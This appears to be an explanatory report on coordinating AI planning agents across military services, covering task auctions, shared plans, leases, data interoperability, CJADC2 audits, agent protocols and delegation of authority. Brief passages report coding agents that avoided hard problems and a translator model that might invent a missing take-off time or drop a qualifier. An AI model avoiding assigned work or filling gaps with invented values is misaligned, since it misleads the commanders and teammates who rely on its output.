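When messages are lost, the agents' tables differ. In one test in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026), four simulated robots stood still and exchanged messages until they had divided ten places to visit among themselves. With perfect communication, an auction method called ACBBA reached a plan and kept it in 98 of 100 trials. When the simulator dropped half the messages, the robots found a complete plan without duplicates in 35 trials and kept it in only nine.

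Two other methods succeeded in all 100 trials at that level of loss. In HIPC, each robot predicts what its teammates will do and plans around them. In DMCHBA, each robot uses a version of the Hungarian method to work out the whole team's assignment for itself, then does its own part without sending any bids. But DMCHBA needs every robot to start from the same facts, as they did in this test. If an Army agent and a Navy agent had different fuel figures for the tiltrotor, each could calculate a good plan that didn't match the other's.

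The robots did less well once they were moving. Across the conditions with degraded communication, even the method with the least duplication averaged more than one wasted visit per mission, because robots kept heading for places a teammate had already reached. In the example, a tiltrotor would land to collect soldiers who had already left on the transport.

When messages are being lost, some task-allocation methods seem to work better if robots commit to fewer future tasks. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), Lott and Honary varied how many tasks a robot could claim ahead of time. With perfect communication, robots using the ACBBA method travelled least in total when they could claim up to twelve. With a quarter of the messages lost, a limit of two worked best, and keeping the limit at twelve added about 14% to their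 travel. Lott and Honary suggest that lost messages leave robots holding claims they should have dropped. Another method, HIPC, still did well with long lists.

Staffs can also mix the two approaches. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* describes a system that varies how much work a central controller assigns and how much the agents assign among themselves. A joint task force might have the central controller assign medical evacuations and let agents bid for routine cargo deliveries.

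### A shared plan

A shared plan is a document that lists which aircraft has which job, and when. Every agent can read it and propose changes, and no one announces tasks or collects bids.

Suppose the agents start with a plan in which each service meets its own need, for a total of 245 minutes. The Army agent finds that the tiltrotor is much faster at the evacuation and proposes that the helicopter and the tiltrotor swap jobs. The total falls to 165 minutes, and the wounded wait 30 minutes instead of 90. The Air Force agent then proposes that its transport take the wounded and the tiltrotor take the fuel. The total falls to 150 minutes, but the wounded now wait 50. The Army agent might well object, so there has to be some way to choose between the two plans.

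A swap also has to go through as a single change. If the helicopter moves to the parts job and the link fails before the tiltrotor's entry changes, both aircraft will be assigned to the ship and none to the wounded.

Designs of this kind go back to the "blackboard" systems of around 1980, in which several programs worked on one problem by writing to a shared workspace. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a modern version in which language-model agents communicate only through the board. One agent looks for contradictions and names the agents involved, but a control unit still chooses which agent acts next. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) notes that other recent blackboard systems also keep a controller, so their agents tend to be only partly equal.

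Experience at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, suggests why. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor's agents first coordinated as equals through one shared file, which an agent had to lock before claiming a task. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

Cursor then let all the agents read files freely and rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This worked better, but with no agent in charge, they made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. The company eventually settled on planners that create tasks and workers that carry them out. An air operation differs from a software project, but agents from three services could similarly each leave the 120-minute parts run to another.

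Civil drone traffic is probably a closer comparison, because it involves separate organisations that don't take orders from each other. Each company that manages drone flights looks after its own customers and files a reservation for each flight. *Permissioned Blockchain in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025) says a reservation includes the block of airspace, the time window, the intended flight and its priority. A shared registry lets the companies find each other's reservations but doesn't store the flight data. A company adding a flight must quote version numbers to prove that it checked for conflicts against up-to-date information.

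In *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, Jessen (2025) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated a new restriction that forced 40 planned flights to replan while one drone already in the air had 60 seconds to get a new plan accepted. Whenever one company's change went through, any other company in the middle of a check had to start again. When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the slower checks took nearly 30 seconds each, which used up about half of the airborne drone's time before anyone had worked out a new route.

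Jessen also found that the registry's first-come, first-served rule favours whoever has the faster connection. The system always rejected one flight at first, but accepted it more often as he slowed the rival company's connection. In a joint force, a ship on a congested satellite link could keep losing airspace to a headquarters with a fibre cable, however urgent the ship's flight was. Jessen concludes that such systems need some way to coordinate or prioritise requests.

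An agent that loses its link can still read its last copy of the plan instead of waiting for an orchestrator. But that copy goes out of date, and the agent can't report its own changes. In *HearthNet*, a returning agent has to fetch the current record before the system will accept its commands.

### Reservations that expire

Whichever method the services use, an agent can reserve a resource and then stop responding. The Air Force transport could sit on the runway all afternoon because a disconnected agent had reserved it. The usual remedy is a lease, a reservation that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it.

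For example, suppose the Navy agent reserves a corridor to the hospital for 20 minutes from 14:00. While it is in contact, it renews the lease every few minutes. If it stops replying at 14:05, the lease runs out after the last agreed period, and the system can offer the corridor to another aircraft without anyone needing to know why the agent stopped.

*Token Coherence* (2026) gives an agent a lease of 30 seconds by default to finish editing a shared document, after which the system restores the previous version. Its author found that this could throw away good work because a language model was still writing when the lease ran out. A longer lease avoids that but keeps the document locked for longer when an agent has failed.

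It also helps to check on the agent holding a shared resource. In tests of *LeaseGuard* (2026), a program that controls access to shared resources, another agent could take a resource from one that was still working because the first agent's time had run out. The paper concludes that the system needs a reliable way to renew an agent's time or a check on the health of the agent holding the resource.

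The silent agent can also cause a problem when it reconnects. Suppose the Army helicopter has the corridor by 14:25, and the Navy agent comes back and tries to change the route as if it still held the lease. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends numbering each period of ownership. The Navy agent held the corridor under number 7 and the Army agent holds it under number 8, so the system that controls the corridor refuses any command marked 7. This protects the plan even if nobody has notified the Navy agent that it lost the lease.

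The tiltrotor may still be in the corridor after its lease expires. Before the system gives the airspace to someone else, it needs a radar track, a report from another aircraft or a long enough wait for the tiltrotor to have left. The tiltrotor also needs a standing instruction to leave before its lease ends if it can't renew. How much freedom it should have after losing contact is a wider question of command. Leases on aircraft have a similar limit, because a transport with patients on board isn't free for another job even if its lease has expired.

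### Who gets the airspace?

Militaries already manage airspace partly through temporary reservations. Under NATO's airspace control doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*, a unit that needs a block of airspace sends a request to a coordination centre. The centre resolves conflicts between requests and publishes an order listing who has which block and when. Each reservation lasts for the period of the order or for a stated time. US orders typically run for 24 hours, which is very long compared with software leases, but controllers can make changes between orders.

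The doctrine also sets out who settles disputes. An airspace control authority, usually the air component commander, runs the system for the joint force commander but has no power to forbid another component's operation. If the authority and a component commander can't agree, the joint force commander decides. Agents could handle most of the requests and suggest compromises, and the remaining disputes would follow this existing process. But a joint force commander can't rule on hundreds of small conflicts an hour.

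Low airspace is more complicated because the airspace control authority often sets a coordinating altitude and hands the air below it to other controllers, such as the Army's. An evacuation flight that climbs through that altitude may need permission from two organisations. Its agent would have to get both reservations or neither, for the same reason that a swap of jobs has to be a single change.

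Drones are crowding the airspace just above ground troops, and the services are arguing about it. The U.S. Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude*, an advisory dated 2023 that cites references from 2025, objects to terms such as "air littoral" that joint planners have started to use for this space. It maintains that the air and land domains remain separate and that existing doctrine is sound. But it lists as an open question who has the authority to prevent friendly losses when crewed aircraft, drones and ground fire conflict. Software can't settle that question for the services, and an agent built by one service may have that service's answer built in.

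NATO air controllers prefer positive control, in which they identify and track aircraft electronically and talk to them. If those links fail, they switch to procedural control, a less efficient but more robust method that relies on routes, airspace blocks and times agreed beforehand. Agents could do the same by carrying a timetable that stays valid when the network goes down. Aircraft would wait for reserved slots that nobody was using, but they would know where not to fly.

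*Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) describes planning as one of several layers of protection against collisions in civil drone traffic. Operators keep planned flights apart, other measures deal with conflicts that develop in the air, and onboard collision avoidance is the last resort.

### What should the plan minimise?

All of these methods need someone to say what counts as a good plan. The example has at least two reasonable answers:

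| Plan | Total minutes | Wounded reach hospital | Parts arrive | Fuel arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each service meets its own need | 245 | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| Auction: evacuation, fuel, parts | 220 | 30 | 120 | 70 |
| Lowest total | 150 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Wounded first, then lowest total | 165 | 30 | 60 | 75 |

The last two plans treat the ship identically, but one gets the wounded to hospital 20 minutes sooner and the other gets the fuel to the airfield 35 minutes sooner. If every minute counts the same, the 150-minute plan is better. If a minute of the wounded's time counts *w* times as much as any other minute, that plan's weighted total is 50*w* + 100 minutes and the other's is 30*w* + 135. The totals are equal when *w* is 1.75, and above that the wounded should take the tiltrotor.

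Most people would probably set *w* well above 1.75. But if the hospital can only stabilise the wounded, and the aircraft that will take them to surgery is waiting at the airfield without fuel, the 150-minute plan might save more lives. An agent would need this information, as well as how much risk to one group of people the commander will accept in order to help another.

Here, the plan with the lowest total also finishes all the work soonest, after 60 minutes, but these two goals often conflict. When Lott and Honary let ACBBA's robots claim twelve tasks ahead instead of one, with perfect communication, total travel fell by 19%, but the longest route, their measure of how late the last robot finishes, grew by about 46%. A few robots were doing long, efficient rounds while the others did less. A commander who is short of fuel might accept the later finish, but one with people stranded on a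 beach probably wouldn't.

Choices like this can easily end up inside the software. One method in Lott and Honary's benchmark scored plans by the longest route plus 0.05 times the total travel. The 0.05 was reasonable for an experiment, but in a military planning agent, a contractor might choose such a number years before the operation, and the commander might never see it.

The joint force commander should set these priorities, or leave them to a supported commander. Instead of picking a value for *w*, she could tell the agents to put the wounded first unless that delays the fuel by more than half an hour, and to ask her if it does. In this example the delay is 35 minutes, so they would have to ask.

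## Why do the services' systems fail to share data and meaning?

Auctions and shared plans depend on each agent being able to read what the others send, and agents from different services often can't. Interoperability is the ability of systems from different owners to exchange information, interpret it the same way and act on it. For agents it has roughly four layers: a working link, a common message format, a shared meaning for the contents, and a common way to request work. Two systems can be compatible at one layer but not at the next.

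### One offer of help, four ways to fail

Suppose the Army's agent in the coastal evacuation wants to offer its helicopter for the parts run to the damaged ship.

The offer may never arrive, because the Army's and the ship's radios might use different signals or encryption keys. Even with a good connection, the Army agent may run on a secret network and the Navy agent on one shared with coalition partners, with no approved route between them.

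Even when the link works, the data can be in the wrong format. Soldiers usually give positions as grid references, strings of letters and digits that mark a square on a map, while sailors use latitude and longitude. A Navy program that expects latitude and longitude will probably reject the grid reference and report an error, so people at least know there is a problem to fix.

Mistakes about meaning are worse, because every program reports success. In an invented example, both services' messages have a status field, and the Army agent fills it with "ready". The Army uses the word for a helicopter that mechanics have cleared to fly, but the Navy uses it for one with a crew on board that can leave at once. The Navy agent predicts that the parts will arrive after the 60-minute flight, but they take 150 minutes because the Army pilots are asleep and need 90 minutes to get up and prepare.

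The agents may also lack a common way to request work. The Army agent asks the Air Force agent to fly the parts instead and receives the reply "received". It treats this as a yes, but the Air Force agent has only logged the message, so no aircraft leaves. The agents need standard ways to accept, refuse or cancel a request and to report progress, as well as a rule for how to interpret a missing reply.

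Human staffs make these mistakes too, but they often catch them by asking. A liaison officer who once waited two hours for a "ready" helicopter will ask whether "ready" includes the crew. An agent might also ask, but only if something gives it a reason to doubt its interpretation of the word.

### The 2025 audit of CJADC2

The Pentagon has been working on this problem since 2019, when it set goals for Joint All-Domain Command and Control. In 2023 it added "Combined", the military term for work with allies, to the name, making the acronym CJADC2. It requested over $1.4 billion for related activities in fiscal year 2025. CJADC2 is a concept meant to guide many separate purchases, so auditors have no single system to test.

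GAO examined the effort from December 2022 to April 2025 at the request of the House Armed Services Committee. Its auditors read classified and unclassified plans and interviewed officials from the services and all eleven combatant commands, so the audit is better evidence of how the Pentagon manages the problem than of how well any particular link performs.

Officials call retyping data from one system into another the "swivel chair". It is slow, and the Pentagon's strategy warns that AI tools can't sort through data held in separate systems. But the person retyping also does some translation. An analyst who retypes "ready" may know that the Army means something different by it than another service does. If software takes over the copying, somebody has to put that knowledge into the software, and the analyst may never have written it down.

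The original aim was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard this as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the team coordinating CJADC2 finished a more modest list of twelve functions for its systems to perform. The functions include generating courses of action, monitoring whether an operation is meeting its objectives, and sharing data with allies. Officials in the military departments welcomed the list.

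GAO still found no framework for deciding which projects to fund or for measuring progress. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their work fitted into CJADC2. Some wanted to help but asked which efforts to prioritise, since so many offices were tackling the same problems in different ways. GAO's examples include large data-sharing projects at eight combatant commands, alongside the programmes of the three military departments. Each project may make sense for its owner, but nobody could show that the projects together formed a joint system.

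Tight budgets are part of the reason, because they give a service more incentive to pay for its own equipment than for a connection that mainly helps someone else. Contractors have also built systems with proprietary interfaces, which can stop the government from connecting other software without the contractor's help.

The audit did find some progress. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, was running experiments about every three months to connect existing systems. In one, it connected two large systems so that planners could immediately see whether they could supply a proposed course of action. Before that, Central Command's planners collected operational and logistics information separately and combined it in documents and slides. Some other commands adopted the connection, but GAO found that lessons from the experiments did not spread widely.

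### Classification

Data about an operation can reveal where friendly forces are or how an intelligence agency learned something. The services therefore classify much of it, and rules often keep data at each classification level on separate networks. A military department can decide how secret its data is, but that doesn't authorize it to move the data between levels. Officials told GAO that these transfers caused some of the largest delays in sharing.

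Labels that exclude foreigners are another barrier. GAO heard about a secret database that was critical to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia but had a label barring all foreign nationals. Officials can find it hard to change such a label even when they agree it is too strict. Missing agreements between allies can also limit sharing. The United States may share data with both Australia and Japan, but it can't put them in the same data-sharing environment if they have no agreement with each other.

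The CJADC2 team's leaders said fixing this was beyond their remit, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of no one else working on it.

Colonel Richard Becker of the Army's intelligence command wants to put all the data on one network, and points out that "Banks do it". In GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration*, he complains that policy requires separate networks for different classifications and partners. One network would make sharing much easier, but it would depend heavily on every record carrying the right label, and officials would still have to decide what Japan may see.

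Agents make the labels harder to manage because they combine information. A list of fuel deliveries and a list of port closures might each be harmless, but a summary of both shows where a force is about to land. An agent that can read secret and unclassified data could also accidentally include a secret detail in an unclassified answer.

Militaries use devices called guards to pass approved data between networks of different classification. A guard works best on fixed fields, such as a number that must lie between set limits. Free text usually needs a more complicated filter or a human reviewer, and language-model agents produce a lot of free text. Services that want their agents to work across classification levels may have to limit them to short, structured messages, which gives up some of the flexibility that made the agents attractive.

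### What has changed since the audit

GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to guide investments and track progress, find a way to share lessons from experiments and real operations, and identify and address the main obstacles, such as classification. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly with the first, arguing that its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would serve that purpose once it matured. GAO still listed all three as open in July 2026, meaning it had not confirmed enough action to close them, though the Pentagon may have done more than GAO had confirmed.

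The Pentagon has changed how it manages Maven. A March 2026 memo ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record and asked for a "CJADC2 Acceleration Plan". According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the plan was to consider whether one manager should oversee all of CJADC2 and answer for its results. Such a manager could supply much of what GAO found missing.

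The Pentagon then asked for far more money. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) traces the budget line that pays for Maven and related software:

| Fiscal year | Planned or requested |
|---|---|
| 2025 | more than $103 million |
| 2026 | more than $240 million |
| 2027 | more than $2 billion |
| 2028 to 2031 | more than $1.9 billion a year |

The 2027 request includes over $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, more than the nearly $1.3 billion ceiling the Pentagon had set for Palantir's Maven contract through 2029. Officials wrote that the money would replace "fragmented deployments" of the software with tools the whole joint force could use, and bring command software into a single interface. They also promised testing standards and clear lines of accountability. Another $60 million would pay for a browser-based command centre for users with poor connections.

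It is easier to buy access to systems than to connect them. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was already using Maven by March. In August, after a new director had taken over the programme, a Pentagon official did not clarify how far CJADC2 integration had got or whether every command could use the newest tools through Maven, but said the department was still evaluating its options, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The Pentagon was asking for more than eight times the previous year's funding while GAO's recommendation about measuring progress remained open.

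### Data links and translators

The oldest remedy is a tactical data link, a radio network that carries short messages in a fixed format. Link 16, the best known, connects many American and allied aircraft, ships and ground units. It divides every 12 seconds into 1,536 time slots, and each participant transmits in the slots that planners assign to it. The messages come from a catalogue of types, which have set fields for data such as an aircraft's position, speed and fuel.

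This covers the link, the format and a fair amount of the meaning, since the standard defines each field. It also has messages for assigning a task and replying to the assignment. But its capacity is small by modern standards, and a new type of message is of little use until engineers have updated the equipment at both ends. The messages also have no natural place for an agent to explain that it is requesting the transport because the hospital is about to run out of beds.

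Many Army ground units use another family of messages, so gateways translate between the two by receiving a message on one link, rewriting it and sending it on another. Companies are trying to make gateways easier to update. The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) reports that the defence contractor Ultra I&C has released one that works through the cloud and has military authorisation to update continuously. A vice-president at Lockheed Martin, which also sells translation software, told the magazine that most US defence systems communicate in "about a dozen different software languages".

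If the services' systems use twelve data languages and each pair of languages needs its own translator, engineers have to build 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 two-way translators. If each translator instead converts between one language and a common format, they need only twelve. Adding a thirteenth language takes twelve more translators in the first design and one in the second.

The common format saves a lot of work, but it can only carry information it has fields for. Suppose the Army reports four grades of readiness and the common format has only "ready" and "not ready". The translator must reduce the four grades to two, and the agent receiving the data can't recover the lost distinctions.

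Gateways can also create duplicate tracks. If two networks report the same helicopter under different track numbers and the software fails to match them, an agent will treat them as two helicopters. In the task-allocation example, the orchestrator could then assign a job to each.

### The shared architecture for uncrewed jets

A government-owned reference architecture is meant to prevent the problem before anyone builds the equipment. It describes the main parts of a system and the interfaces between them, and because the government owns the description, any company can build a part that fits.

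The Air Force's clearest example is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) for Collaborative Combat Aircraft. It separates the software that decides how to carry out a mission from the aircraft and its safety-critical flight software. The Air Force's policy is therefore to buy the mission autonomy separately from the aircraft (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). It can then change the mission software without affecting airworthiness (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). The Air Force published the technical standards in July 2026.

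The separation seems to work. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that RTX Collins put its software on a General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI put its own on an Anduril aircraft. According to news reports collected on the Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page, both programs have since flown on both manufacturers' aircraft, and one aircraft switched programs in mid-flight.

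The services have also agreed to share more than the Air Force's own design. Aviation Week's *How the U.S. Services Are Teaming For Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps adopted a common baseline for command and control, communications, autonomy and mission systems on collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). General Dale White, who ran the Air Force programme, gave Defense Daily a slightly different list that includes the ground equipment. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy, Air Force Close To Agreement On CCA Operations* describes a further plan for the Navy and Air Force to share control of each other's uncrewed aircraft.

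The Navy used A-GRA interfaces on two target drones in a December 2025 demonstration. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) calls them "the Navy's" interfaces. That may be only a matter of wording, but keeping a standard common to all the services takes continuing work. If each service adds its own fields and updates on its own schedule, two aircraft can nominally comply with A-GRA and still not work together.

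The standard may also extend to allies. Boeing's programme director for the MQ-28, an uncrewed jet developed in Australia, says American and Australian pilots will have the technical ability to take turns controlling the same aircraft (Trimble, 2026, *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S*). The United States gave Australia the interface standards under a 2021 agreement. The two governments still have to decide when a pilot may take over. How one agent can determine what another is allowed to do is a separate problem.

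A-GRA has a more basic limit for agents from different services. It is mainly a standard for connecting autonomy software to an aircraft, which isn't enough to ensure that two autonomy programs interpret the same message the same way. A Navy jet and an Air Force jet could each accept any company's software, and "hold here" could still permit different actions on each.

### Other standards for other vehicles

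The Navy has a separate standard for uncrewed boats and submarines, the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA). According to a briefing by PEO USC (2024), the Navy office that buys these vessels, UMAA is meant to let programmes reuse software and let companies contribute individual components instead of whole systems. It defines a data model, which specifies what each piece of information means, and a set of standard software services for the vessel.

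Messages travel over DDS, a commercial standard. RTI, which sells DDS software, describes it as the common framework for connecting UMAA's services. In DDS, a program publishes data on a named topic, and any program subscribed to that topic receives it. A navigation program can publish the boat's position without knowing which other programs need it. This makes parts easier to replace, but DDS can't get messages to a submarine that has dived out of contact.

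Small manufacturers may struggle to meet such a standard, so MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, offers a hardware and software kit in *A Low-Cost Solution for the U.S. Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture Compliance*. The kit is for connecting small boats that run open-source controllers.

The Army has its own interoperability profiles for ground robots, based on an older family of robot messages called JAUS. A joint orchestrator that directs a jet, a boat and a ground robot may therefore need three interfaces, even if every vehicle follows its standard. Some of the differences are justified, since a boat's interface doesn't need a field for minimum flying speed. But all three vehicles have a position, a fuel state and a current task, and the services could agree on how to represent these without merging the rest of their standards.

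The standards also help only if programme managers choose to use them. GAO's April 2025 audit cites an earlier finding that several weapons programmes had not made full use of open architectures, partly because the Pentagon gave programmes too little incentive to plan for them.

### Protocols for agents

None of these military standards was written for language-model agents that hand each other open-ended work. Software companies have developed protocols that come closer.

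The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how an agent uses tools. A tool's owner runs a server that lists each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it requires. An agent can read the list and call any tool on it. If the Air Force made its cargo schedule available through an MCP server, an Army agent could find out how to query it from the server's list, without engineers writing a connection specifically for those two systems.

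Google introduced Agent2Agent, or A2A, in 2025 to let one agent give work to another. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and how to contact it. Another agent sends it a message, which can start a task with a tracked state, such as submitted, working, waiting for input, completed, failed or rejected. Tracking the state would have prevented the misunderstanding over "received", because the Army agent would have seen that the parts run had been submitted but not started.

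However, neither protocol defines what the words in a message mean. The Air Force agent could mark the parts run as "completed" when the aircraft lands at the nearest airfield, while the Army agent interprets "completed" to mean that the ship has the parts. MCP can check that a status field contains text, but not that both services mean the same thing by it. The protocols also have no standard fields for tactical control or a supported commander's priorities, though the services could add their own. If each service adds different ones, their systems will again be incompatible.

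Both protocols come from an industry with good internet connections. A helicopter behind a hill may lose its connection, so the services would still need a more robust underlying link and rules for handling a task that gets stuck in the "working" state.

The people connecting agents to Army systems seem to find this work harder than choosing a model. David Markowitz, the Army's chief data officer, said at the event GovCIO Media covered that speed depended less on having the best algorithm than on how easily the Army could fit an agent into its existing work.

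### Can a language model do the translating?

A language model can often read a format that nobody has written a translator for, and it can use context that a conventional translator would ignore. If an Army note lists a helicopter as "good to go once the crew has slept", a model could report to the Navy agent that the helicopter will be available later. A fixed program might detect only "good to go" and report "ready". This ability could be very useful to a joint force with a dozen languages and many spreadsheets.

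A model that translates messages between the services' systems makes different errors from a gateway. If the Navy's form requires a take-off time and the Army's message has none, a conventional program will usually stop or leave the field blank. A model might fill in a likely time, which looks like a real one. It might also shorten "the bridge is passable for light vehicles" to "the bridge is passable". Because it can translate the same message differently each time, a successful test is weaker evidence that it will translate the next message correctly.

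Even a small error rate could matter. If a model translated 99.9% of messages correctly and a headquarters exchanged 20,000 messages a day, about 20 would be wrong every day, and the staff wouldn't know which ones. This may be acceptable if most are routine weather reports, but one could give the wrong position for a field hospital.

Translating each message back and comparing it with the original would catch a lost qualifier or a garbled number. It would not catch the mistake about the helicopter, because the word "ready" stays the same in both translations. The model needs both services' definitions, and if nobody has written them down, it can only guess from how people seem to use the word.

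For routine messages, it is probably safer to use the model once, when engineers are building the translator. The model can read both manuals and propose how each field should match. People from both services can correct the proposal, and ordinary software can then apply it the same way every time. The model would then do live translation only for notes and reports that don't fit a fixed format. For those, the receiving agent should get the original text along with the translation, and the model should be able to mark a field as unknown.

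### One common system or many connected ones?

The simplest way to avoid translation is for all the services to use the same system. If they all work in Maven, they can share its data model and its definition of "ready", and engineers can fix a mistake once. Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, reports that the Coast Guard is also pursuing the platform.

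Making Maven a programme of record may also help the services use it well. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Navy officer, told DefenseScoop that the status signals to the services that they should organise training and maintenance. But she thinks Maven grew so quickly because it had very little structure, and wonders whether the new status will stifle the innovation that made it popular.

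Critics worry most about dependence on one company. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir makes Maven the platform that all others run on, it would "lock them in for a decade". Officials from several organisations had raised a similar concern with GAO about an AI software suite that the CDAO used in its experiments. The budget request includes money for other companies to build applications on Maven, which would give the Pentagon a choice of applications but leave it dependent on Palantir for the underlying platform.

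With a shared platform, one wrong definition could mislead every headquarters at once, and an outage could leave all of them without their usual tools. The platform is also unlikely to be the only system. CDAO officials told GAO that there would be no single data repository or integration layer across the Pentagon.

The alternative is a federated system, in which each service keeps its own software and connects it to the others through agreed interfaces. A service can choose software that suits its work, replace a poor supplier and carry on if another service's system fails. But the connections need constant maintenance. Whenever one service changes a data field, someone has to check every connection that uses it, and a service has little reason to pay for a check that mostly benefits the others.

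The Pentagon is doing some of both. Maven is spreading among the joint headquarters, while the Army is expanding its own command network on a different platform. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that the contract will pay to extend the version of the network built on Anduril's Lattice software to more units, starting with I Corps. An Army agent on Lattice and a joint agent on Maven would still need a connection that both sides maintain.

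How good that connection has to be depends on its purpose. The former official called a platform for sharing a picture of the operation and one for command and control "two fundamentally different things". A shared picture needs only the first three layers, and a person looking at it can question a strange entry. Agents that assign each other work through the connection also need the fourth layer, because a misunderstanding between them can result in an aircraft being moved before anyone has checked.

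A joint force could let the services use different software but require common tests. Before an exercise, the staff could send every service's agent the same few hundred messages and ask when each aircraft could leave. If the Army's agent answers "in 90 minutes" and the Navy's answers "now" for the same helicopter, the staff will know before it takes off that the agents interpret the same message differently.

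## How does one agent know what another is allowed to do?

An agent that interprets a message correctly still has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose the destroyer off the coast carries a Navy agent that fits routine requests into the ship's schedule. At noon on Wednesday, an agent that claims to work for the land component commander sends it a message asking for the ship to move to the southern beach by 16:00 and send 5,000 litres of fuel ashore for the Army's trucks.

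The Navy agent has to establish who sent the request, on whose authority, and whether that authority covers the request and is still in force. Suppose the sender is genuine and the land commander has tactical control of the destroyer until Thursday evening. That control covers moving the ship but not its fuel, so the Navy agent should put the move to the captain and refer the fuel request to the naval component's staff. If the same message arrives on Friday, the agent should refuse both parts.

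A watch officer would settle this by checking the order or phoning someone whose voice he knows. An agent needs the same information in a form it can verify.

### An identity for each agent

Any program can put the Army's name on a message, so agents need a way to prove who they are. They usually do this with digital signatures. The Army agent signs each message with a private key that it keeps secret. The Navy agent checks the signature with a matching public key, which shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate, signed by an organisation that both services trust, links the public key to a particular agent. Each message also needs a time and a serial number, so that the Navy agent can reject a genuine request that someone has recorded and sent again later.

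The fullest official advice on this is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five other agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States), including the US National Security Agency. It recommends giving every agent its own identity and keys, and making each one prove that it is running the expected, unmodified code.

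Many agents use a person's identity instead of their own. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US standards agency, describes people sharing their passwords with agents as a common pattern. Such an agent can do whatever its user can do, and the records show the user doing it. If an Army major gives his login to three agents, the Navy can't tell which of them sent a request, or whether the major sent it himself. Other agents carry access keys that last for months and work for anyone who has a copy.

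The US services already share a system that issues digital certificates to their people, which they could extend to agents. A coalition partner's agent would carry a certificate from its own government, and the United States would have to decide whether to trust that certificate.

### A chain that leads back to a person

The Navy can know which agent sent a request without knowing what that agent is allowed to ask for. The major may be able to approve convoys and read personnel files, but an agent that schedules beach pick-ups needs to do neither, so its permissions should be narrower than his.

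In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an agent's owner is the human responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. In the paper's example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and she remains its owner after that permission ends. In a joint operation, the owner and the person delegating could belong to different services. For example, a Navy officer could own an agent that acts for the land commander for two days.

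For the destroyer, the chain of permissions might look like this:

| Who gives permission | Who receives it | What it allows | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force commander | Land component commander | Tactical control of the destroyer | Thursday 18:00 |
| Land component commander | A major on her staff | Requests in her name to move the ship between the port and the southern beach | Thursday 18:00 |
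| The major | Army planning agent | The same requests, in daylight only | Wednesday 20:00 |
| Army planning agent | Army scheduling agent | One request to move the ship to the southern beach | Wednesday 16:00 |

Only the first row transfers command authority. The scheduling agent may do only what all four rows allow, and none of them covers fuel. If each giver signs a row, the Navy agent can check the rows in order until it reaches a commander it already recognises. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) proposes this kind of ordered chain, leading back to a trusted root.

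In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a person can also let agents pass authority on only a fixed number of times, or only under set conditions. The major could let the planning agent hand work to one other Army agent but forbid that second agent to pass it to a contractor's agent.

Agents don't yet have a standard way to do all this. When agent A delegates a task to agent B, according to *AIP* (2026), "no mechanism verifies A's authority, constrains B's scope, or records the delegation". The paper lists seven properties that agent identity requires and finds no existing solution that has more than four of them. It is also promoting its own design, so other researchers might draw up a different list. That design is a token, a small digital pass, that gains a signed section each time a task is handed over. Each new section can narrow the permissions but can't widen them.

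That cryptographic guarantee only stops the planning agent from passing on permissions it doesn't have. The planning agent can still give the scheduler all of its own permissions when the scheduler needs permission for only one request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the choice of which permissions to pass on may depend on a model.

Limits on totals need a separate check. Suppose the naval staff lets the Army's agents draw a combined 10,000 litres of fuel a day, and three agents each request 5,000 litres within the same second. Each request is within the limit, but together they total 15,000 litres. *Provable Authority* (2026) handles this by reserving the requested amount against the total before issuing a single-use pass.

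### Expiry and revocation

Every permission in the table has an end time, because expiry works even when the ship is out of contact. As with the airspace leases, the Navy agent needs only a clock to tell when a permission has ended. Revocation, which cancels a permission early, works only if a message gets through.

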